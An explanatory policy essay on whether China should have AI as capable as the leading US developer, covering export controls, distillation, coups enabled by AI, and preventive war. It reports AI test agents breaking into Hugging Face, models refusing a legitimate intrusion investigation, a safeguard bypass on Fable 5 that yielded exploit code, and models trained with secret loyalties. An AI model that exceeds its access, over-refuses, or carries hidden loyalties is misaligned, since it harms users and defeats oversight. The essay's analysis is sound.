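# Should rival powers such as China have AI as capable as the leading developer's? The arguments and their feasibility

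## What would it mean to equalise AI capability?

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, and the American ones are ahead. Equalising AI capability means deliberately narrowing that lead, either by giving the rival more access to what the leader has or by holding the leader back. US policy has worked against this since October 2022, when Washington began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Some writers nonetheless think that a very large lead is dangerous in itself, because its holder might use it to dominate everyone else, or a frightened rival might launch a preventive attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Others think the danger lies in the United States and its allies losing their lead.

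### What a model is, and what it takes to run one

Which AI systems count as "frontier" changes over time. Claude Fable 5, which the leading US developer Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, was briefly the most capable system in the world. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about five weeks after that launch, and that independent evaluators placed it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems.

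Any such model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Both use compute, meaning computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Two countries with the same model can still be very unequal if one has far less compute for inference. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a country with 10,000 times less inference compute than its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies of a model. If each copy does the work of one engineer, that country could have the equivalent of ten engineers while its rival has 100,000.

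Most American frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. This difference mattered in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for download. By Cain's account, the company's security staff asked leading American models to help reconstruct the break-in, but the models refused, since investigating an intrusion can look like assisting one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers and used it for the investigation.

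A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a weaker "student" model trains on a stronger "teacher" model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts allegedly asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces ready-to-use training material. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with these laboratories and supports chip restrictions. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found the practice in mainstream industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.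 Reuters also reported that distillation is not illegal, that developers elsewhere use it too, and that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

Export controls require a licence to supply certain goods or services to listed countries or firms. The US Commerce Department issued its first big package of controls on AI chips in October 2022 and widened it a year later, with the stated purpose of restraining China's military modernisation. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* covers this history. The rules dealt with shipping chips, and the position on renting them was less clear. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently still rent time on them in data centres in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects that demand to a surge of chip imports into Southeast Asia.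 A US rule of November 2026 aims to stop such renting, which the industry calls remote access.

### Why a few months might matter

Being six months behind is a nuisance in most industries, but people think it could be much worse in AI for two reasons.

One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note (Goujon and Reynolds, December 2026), treats it as a spectrum. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune how chips run. The full version, in which models build their successors with no human involvement, is not yet possible but may be close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

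The other idea is decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, describes two ways such a system might deliver the advantage. It might cripple an adversary's military command systems through cyberattack, or it might improve itself until rivals cannot match the science of whoever controls it. Dan Wang is sceptical because he expects Chinese laboratories to follow close behind any American breakthrough, and he notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. He allows an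 exception for an advantage that is decisive immediately, which is largely the case that worries others.

The arguments for and against equalising AI capability both depend heavily on whether full self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or play out gradually. If a lead of a few months could become permanent superiority, narrowing it looks urgent to people who fear domination by the leader, and giving any of it away looks reckless to people who fear domination by China. If the effects are gradual, both arguments are much weaker.

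### One firm's lead and one country's lead

People debating this question often conflate two gaps in AI capability, the one between the leading firm and all other firms and the one between the United States and China. Each gap can change independently of the other. One American company could pull far ahead of its American competitors while a Chinese laboratory stayed close behind it. Or three American companies could be about equally capable, with every Chinese developer far behind them.

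The two countries' AI industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Private companies hold most of the American lead, so the US government does not simply own it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares US private investment in AI of more than $109 billion in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. He also describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model was supporting US military operations in Iran. In China, Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command.

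The right remedy depends on whether the worry is one company's lead or one country's. If Washington made the top US laboratory license its best model to its American competitors, that would shrink the company's lead without helping China. Selling more chips to Chinese developers would shrink the US lead over China but leave the ranking among American firms unchanged. Someone who fears that one company could seize power therefore needs a further argument for giving that company's technology to China rather than to an American competitor.

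Even the lead between countries is hard to define. Analysts usually state it in months, but they don't always compare the same things. Mint's *America versus China* cites a Mozilla estimate of 4.4 months, which is the gap between top US proprietary models and the best open-weight ones, many but not all of them Chinese. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances are left out. By contrast, Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's engineers, electricity and data are counted as evidence that it is catching up, even though its models have stayed months behind on general benchmarks. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

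### What could a leader hand over?

The mildest option is to let the rival use a model through an online service. The rival gets the model's answers and labour, on the leader's hardware and under the leader's rules. Anthropic, for one, does not currently sell Claude in China. The leader can also switch the service off. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so the company disabled both models for everybody, as Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export control powers of this kind. Commerce lifted it at the end of the month, and access began to return on 1 July, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export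 Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A government that had built its tax offices or military planning around those models would have lost access to them for nearly three weeks. But the leader cannot take back what the rival has already learned from the models' outputs, by distillation or otherwise.

Handing over the weights is a much bigger step. Copying them costs practically nothing, as Goldstein and Salib stress, and whoever has a copy and enough chips can run the model, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copy, though it becomes outdated as the developer produces newer models. In January 2025, US officials issued a rule restricting such transfers. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations,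 with a presumption of denial for nearly every country outside a list of eighteen partners. The Commerce Department later said it would not enforce the rule, and has now rescinded it.

Chips are more general, because a rival can use them to train its own models as well as to run other people's. Whether the leader can take them back depends on where they are. Chips in a Chinese data centre keep working whatever Washington decides next, although Washington can refuse to sell their successors. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware. In that case, the owner can end the contract. The US government also has some control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, chips already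 installed abroad can become subject to a new licence requirement if the data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies on a large scale.

Capability also spreads through knowledge of how to build models, which researchers take with them when they move. Qian mentions two prominent researchers who returned to China from the United States: Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent. Goldstein and Salib would deliberately speed up this spread by merging leading American and Chinese teams into a joint laboratory. No one can withdraw knowledge once it has spread, and unlike a copied model, it also helps build the next generation of models. But it is of little use without compute. Qian notes that chip shortages leave researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas.

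A leader can safely offer only access that it can revoke, which leaves the rival dependent on the leader. But any measure that would change the balance of power is hard to undo if it proves to be a mistake.

### Parity, wider access, or a slower leader

People who favour narrowing the gap do not all want the same end state. The most ambitious is parity, in which neither side's AI gives it a decisive advantage, whether or not the models are identical. Goldstein and Salib want parity and recognise that it requires more than a shared model, so their plan also has the two countries split inference compute roughly equally. They consider a promise to share insufficient, because either government could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

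A more modest aim is to widen access while leaving the leader ahead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a US company is building AI that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments agree that the US will slow development and let China verify that it has. China might also receive the previous generation of models, which would benefit it greatly but still leave it a generation behind. Goujon and Reynolds model a commercial version, in which Chinese firms rent US compute through large American cloud companies. Compute installed in the United States would then peak in 2027 at seven times what Chinese firms can use, and fall to either five or three times by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes.

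The third aim is to slow the leader. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and works at half speed for a year while the rival continues at full speed. The leader makes six months' worth of progress, the rival makes twelve, and the lead shrinks to three months. Amodei's proposal for "pacing", which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development, would have this effect if only the leader did it. He treats that effect as a drawback rather than a goal. His stated purpose is to give safety work time to catch up, and he would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still wants the United States to maintain its export controls.

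All three aims differ from restraint, the subject of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), where the leader keeps its advantage and tries to convince others that it will not use that advantage against them.

### Who holds which view

Goldstein and Salib are the clearest advocates of parity. By contrast, Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI, that compute is the most important ingredient, and that the task is mostly to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. President Trump also wants to keep the lead but rejects calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, names excessive concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two major risks of AI, but this concern is about a company's lead and does not by itself support giving China equal capability.

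Other positions don't fit on that line. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia until late 2026, has argued for selling to China as a way to keep leverage over it. In his view, tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, so rivals would not need equal models to be safe. According to Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has dismissed some of the recent warnings as fearmongering and regards calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. She also quotes Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, who suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that American ones describe.

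That leaves two separate questions. The first is whether equalising is desirable, which depends on whether it would make domination or war less likely without making accidents and misuse more likely. The second is whether anyone could do it, given US law, China's limited supply of chips and Beijing's own efforts to stop relying on American chips.

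## Why might a large lead held by one firm be dangerous?

The claim that no single company should get far ahead in AI rests on four worries. The lead might keep growing, a few people might use it to seize power, others might be too weak to contain the company's mistakes, and a government might take control of the lead. The closest thing to a real case is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April 2026.

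### How a lead can grow

In an invented example, the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and each company's capability doubles every four months. The leader's systems are then about 2.8 times as capable as the rival's (2 to the power of 6/4). Now suppose the leader builds AI that can do most AI research, and its capability starts doubling every month. The rival reaches the same point six months later, when the leader has doubled six times and is 64 times as capable. If the rival then speeds up too, the ratio stays at 64, even though the lead is still six months.

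The slower pace has some basis in Anthropic's estimate, quoted in Gordon M. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that the length of task its models can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Monthly doubling is only a supposition. Task length is also a poor measure of power, since a model that can handle tasks 64 times longer isn't 64 times better at winning a war. And AI research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas, so progress might slow just when the example assumes it will speed up. But the example shows why a lead of only six months isn't reassuring by itself.

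A lead can also grow through customers. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that real-world use is the most powerful source of data for improving models, so a better product attracts more users, whose work helps to improve it further. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, in June, it began keeping all customer data for 30 days, including data from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said that it needed the data to detect misuse and would not train on it, but Thompson suspects that it eventually will. He also describes a force that works against the leaders: American laboratories have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source developers, mainly Chinese ones, then distil and turn into cheap commodities.

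The leader can also make its product less useful to competitors. Fable 5 came with hidden safeguards that weakened its help with building frontier models. According to the system card (the technical document that Anthropic published with the model), these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and users would not be able to tell when they were active. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Researchers objected, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Fable 5 now passes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. But anyone who wants to build a competitor still gets a weaker assistant than Anthropic's own researchers presumably have.

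### Seizing power with fewer people

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups fail when enough of these people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, and they describe three ways it could happen.

- **Replacing human staff.** A head of government or a general could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey that one person, and would no longer need human supporters.
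- **Secret loyalties.** The leaders of an AI company could train a model to serve them covertly. The authors imagine military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. If models help to build their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.
- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders could have sole use of a model that far surpasses humans at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattack. They could use it to build up their power until they were able to take over.

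Of the three routes, only exclusive access requires a lead. A general who replaces soldiers with obedient machines needs capable machines, but it makes little difference whether another company has equally good ones. Secret loyalties depend partly on a lead, because they become more dangerous as more institutions rely on one company's models. Narrowing the gap between companies would therefore have almost no effect on the route that relies on obedient machines.

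There are early signs that AI could do the work of whole teams and be given secret loyalties. The consultancy Booz Allen said that one of its analysts used Mythos to review eight live computer systems in 12 days, which would previously have taken a larger team several months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen was a partner in Anthropic's programme, so this is not independent evidence, and reviewing code is very different from running a ministry. The hidden safeguards in Fable 5 are more relevant to secret loyalties, because they show that a developer can make a model behave differently for selected users without telling them at the time. But Anthropic announced that policy in a public document, and someone planting a secret loyalty would avoid doing so.

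Thompson draws a much stronger conclusion from the same episode. He thinks Anthropic's leaders believe that nobody else should build frontier models, and that the company therefore "effectively wants to have power over everything and everyone". That seems overstated, because a company can want to avoid helping competitors, careless or not, without wanting power over everyone. Anthropic also says that being at the frontier helps it raise standards for everyone. Thompson is more convincing when he says that sincerity is no protection, since people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal. Outsiders can't check the motives of the leading company's leaders, and those leaders may change.

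### Who got access to Mythos?

Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model is a small-scale example of exclusive access. In April 2026 the company said the model was too dangerous for general release and gave it to more than 40 organisations that maintain important infrastructure, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses first. It named 11 of them, all American. Britain was the only other country to get access, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article that ran in the Miami Herald. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and confirmed that it could complete complex cyberattacks that no earlier AI had completed.

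Other governments had to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. European Commission officials met the company at least three times without agreeing on how it would share the model. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency travelled to San Francisco and was briefed on how Mythos worked, but did not get access. Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies had no way to get access, though they use much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected that a company could restrict access using criteria that were "opaque and unappealable".

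The advantage was substantial. According to unwire.hk, some of the organisations in the programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, although Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many the organisations have fixed. In an earlier count in InfoQ (2026), 6,202 of 23,019 issues were high or critical severity. Each flaw is a way into someone's computers until the owner fixes it, so a list of flaws is useful for attack as well as defence. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations.

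But access proved hard to restrict. Within two weeks of the April announcement, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached a version of the model. In June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, US officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to the model's successor, Mythos 5. Such groups were among those the officials most wanted to exclude.

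### What if the leading company makes a mistake?

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. If the world's most capable model were misaligned, people would want a system of similar ability to investigate what it had done and defend against it. If one company were far ahead, no such system would exist. Anthropic warned in the June report that Goldstein discusses that the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, and that people might understand it less and less.

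The Hugging Face break-in, which the company's staff had to investigate with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, was a small example of this problem. The staff needed a model that was good enough for the job and that they could run without anyone's permission, even if it didn't equal the best American models.

Having other models also helps people judge how serious one model's failure is. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but competitors can repeat the test, which would be much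 less informative if no comparable models existed.

However, having more companies at the frontier also means more chances for one of them to make a serious mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each developer has an independent 5% chance of building a dangerously misaligned model. With one developer the risk is 5%, but with five the chance of at least one such model is about 23%. Having five is safer only if the other four can usually contain the misaligned model, and they might not be able to if attacking is easier than defending. The failures also may not be independent, because companies that use similar training methods, or train on each other's outputs, could all make the same mistake. So the worry about one firm's lead supports having a second capable model much more clearly than having as many as possible.

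### When the government takes control

A company with a large lead still has no army or police, but a government has both and can try to direct the company's technology without buying the company.

US officials influenced who could use Mythos well before they issued any formal order. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials worried about security and believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. The NSA already had access by then, and other agencies had been asking for it even though President Trump had told the whole government in February to stop using Anthropic's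 technology.

The June order was much blunter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which turned out to be the one Amazon had found. It cut off Americans too because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

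Washington then chose who regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Everyone else still needed a licence. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would limit the model to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. In Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the need for safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

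Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made several commitments. The company promised officials early access to new models that advance national security capabilities, prompt warnings about misuse, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the dispute left the government with a closer view of Anthropic's next models than any competitor or foreign state has. In December 2026 Anthropic made a newer version, Mythos 5.2, available through a government cloud service to US public-sector security teams that pass its checks.

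One could see all this as a healthy check on a private company. Elected governments are supposed to restrain powerful firms, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the administration wanted Fable back in general release as soon as possible. Courts also restrained the government, at least partly. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in August a federal judge permanently blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding that it violated the company's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld the other, which lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

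But the two kinds of pressure were very unequal. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, so the company could survive losing the government as a customer. The export order took its two best models away from every customer in one evening. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials can use such safety powers to discipline companies that defy them, and that gated releases leave control with a few firms and agencies. No proof has emerged that the June order was a punishment. The Amazon report was real, and the restrictions ended within three weeks. Still, exclusive access is more worrying when a company shares it with a government than when the company holds it alone, because together they have both the technology and the means of coercion.

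### Does any company have a commanding lead?

Public evidence from 2026 does not show one company far ahead of all others across the board. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Thompson found that Fable 5 made GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb", but these are a company's description of its own product and one user's impression. Within three weeks of the Mythos 5 launch, US officials were worried enough about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to seek a limited release, which suggests they did not think Anthropic was alone. By July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third on a leading index. The lead has also changed hands, since OpenAI had it in the years after it launched ChatGPT.

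These comparisons mostly cover released models, but a company's best model may be unreleased. From April until 9 June, a ranking of models that anyone could buy would have left out Mythos. Companies also have reasons to mislead people about what they hold back. A company trying to attract investors may exaggerate how dangerous its secret model is, while one that fears regulation may keep quiet. Companies have also withheld models temporarily before. OpenAI initially held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full later that year.

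A hidden model matters more when capabilities are growing faster. With the invented numbers above, a two-month hidden lead means about 1.4 times the capability if capability doubles every four months, and 4 times if it doubles every month. A company can also use an unreleased model for its own research immediately. Competitors will have unreleased models too, so the size of the lead depends on the gap between the companies' best internal systems, which outsiders can't measure reliably. Audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories could help measure it.

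There is little sign that any one company has a large lead at present, but it seems that this risk could appear quickly. A smaller lead can still matter, as the scramble for Mythos showed, because an AI that is only slightly better than its rivals at most things may be much better at breaking into computers.

### Would a second American company be enough?

If one company might dominate, the obvious remedy is a second American company of about the same strength. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly recommends that AI companies share their frontier systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A Chinese laboratory would be a poor substitute for a second American company. If a group inside the United States tried to seize power, Congress, the courts and the armed forces would need AI that they already had and trusted, and they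 are unlikely to trust a Chinese system.

Equal capability in China would also let Chinese leaders replace their own soldiers and officials with obedient machines. That route to dictatorship doesn't require a lead over anyone, and it might be easier in a country where the Communist Party already commands the AI industry. Parity might stop either country's rulers from dominating the other country while making the rulers of both harder to remove.

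A second American company does not address the fear of government control, though. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's best models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own. A foreign government that had divided its work between the two companies would have had problems with both. According to Anthropic, the order restricting its models made no exception for allies. For someone outside the United States, three equally capable American companies may offer much less choice than they appear to.

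Countries that want protection against Washington therefore need AI that it can't control. China is the most obvious source, but a country could also get some of this capability by running a good open-weight model on its own computers. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind closed ones, and expects an open model with Mythos's abilities by mid-2027. Criminals could also use such a model, and countries relying on it would still be behind the leader. A country that finds even that gap intolerable is worried about American power, and spreading that power across more American companies would not make it safer.

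## Could a widening gap between states provoke a war?

A government that fears the leader's AI and can't match it could also attack. Goldstein and Salib think a country that falls behind mid-race has a strong incentive to do so, since this may be its last chance to stop its rival from gaining permanent military supremacy. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they add that even before anyone has built the decisive system, war now can look better than war later if one side expects the other to leap ahead.

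*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this risk to challenge the case for an American race to superintelligence. Supporters of the race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument. By the same reasoning, however, China and Russia would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to their existence.

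They can think of only three situations in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence would mean, but then they aren't racing and there is no need to beat them. The United States might keep the project secret, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. The last situation is a problem for people who want to equalise capabilities, because narrowing the gap may remove the reason to attack but leave the leader no time for caution.

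### Why wouldn't the two sides make a deal?

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they may still fail to reach one. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously, but once it is strong enough it will want to break the promise, and no higher authority can stop it. Its rival knows this, so if power is about to shift far and fast enough, the rival does better by fighting first.

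A simple version of the argument fits in one line. Let everything the two states dispute be worth 1 in total, with a share *d* of that value lying in the future, after power has shifted, and 1 − *d* in the present. The laggard would win a war with probability *p* now and *q* later, and a war costs it *c*. Fighting now is therefore worth *p* − *c*. If the laggard waits, the most the leader can give it in the present is everything in dispute, worth 1 − *d*. Later the leader has no reason to give more than the laggard could get by fighting at that point, which is *q* − *c*, or nothing if fighting would be worse than giving in. So the laggard fights, whatever the leader offers, if

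*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *q* − *c*)

The table uses invented numbers, with *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.4 throughout.

| Cost of war (*c*) | Later chance of winning (*q*) | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Fights |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Doesn't fight |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Doesn't fight |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Doesn't fight |

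If war is less destructive, the laggard fights if it expects its chances to fall below about 0.32. A limit on how far its chances will fall is therefore enough to keep it at peace, even without equality. But in the second row, the laggard can count on only 0.225 from the future, so to keep the peace the leader has to make up the difference by conceding three quarters of what is in dispute now. A deal exists in the model, but a leader that expects to gain by waiting may still refuse to offer it.

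This version is unfavorable to the laggard because the leader later gives it only the bare minimum. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and can keep whatever the leader would lose by fighting. If the leader would also lose 0.1 by fighting, the laggard in the first row can get 0.235 by waiting. It still fights, but war becomes unavoidable only if its chances fall below about 0.12.

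The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the laggard's chances fall from 0.40 to 0.05 in seven equal steps, with a new bargain at each step, it never fights under the formula in the table, because it loses too little at each step to justify a war. The same decline in one step would lead to war. So the preventive-attack argument, like the argument for a decisive advantage, depends on AI progress being abrupt.

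### Nuclear weapons make an early attack expensive

The last two rows depend mostly on how much harm a war would do, and a war between nuclear powers could harm each side more than losing anything they dispute. Whatever effect AI might later have on nuclear weapons, America's arsenal works now. Katzke and Futerman recognise that a full nuclear exchange would be as bad for China as American superintelligence. They suggest that China might instead launch a limited attack using cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to destroy enough of the project to remove the American lead without provoking all-out retaliation.

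Such an attack might not stay limited. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney notes that China apparently can't fire long-range missiles at the United States that Americans would know were non-nuclear. Washington might mistake a conventional strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war. Hacking a training run or hiring criminals to cut cables is much safer for China, but it may only delay the project. So the attacks most likely to stop an American project are also the most likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

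The nuclear question also depends on whether superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else. If it wouldn't, a state that is behind has much less to fear from waiting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They discuss the question in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The essay points out that nuclear weapons use old technology and aren't networked, and that physics limits how much anyone can learn from a submarine's noise across an ocean.

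They also argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, though it might win most conventional wars in third countries. If the United States lost the race, it could lose the ability to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but not the ability to defend its own territory. If deterrence looks likely to fail, they expect governments to try to save it by dangerous means, such as letting more officers order a launch or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Either step would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war, even if nobody attacked a data centre.

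James Fearon, who developed one of the standard models of preventive war in the 1990s, doubts that AI would shift power enough to cause such a war. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that to gain that much power, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon able to retaliate or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities.

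Fearon points out that North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon seems more convincing than Aschenbrenner on whether a leader could be confident of disarming China, because Aschenbrenner's case depends on the AI succeeding against nearly every weapon at the first attempt. But Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a time and that restoring them would be risky. A frightened government might also go to war without being certain that its weapons would fail.

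### Does Beijing expect to be dominated?

The political scientist Karl Mueller makes that last point in the same collection. Leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false belief that a rival is about to win could start a war as easily as a true one. He cites Japan in 1941, whose government was led into a disastrous war by strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate.

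Delaney breaks the argument into separate claims. He is examining Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of deterrence by sabotage, but his first two claims apply to any preventive attack. He gives his own rough probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will attack or sabotage American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
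- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that the threat of sabotage will hold the United States back, not his estimate of the danger. On the same numbers, there is a 42% chance that China both expects to be disempowered and carries out serious attacks, and a 17% chance that it does both and the United States doesn't back down. The worst escalation would come from that 17%, though in some of those cases the Americans would just carry on in better-protected data centres. These are one researcher's judgements about events with no precedent, and they would change a lot if his first claim proved wrong.

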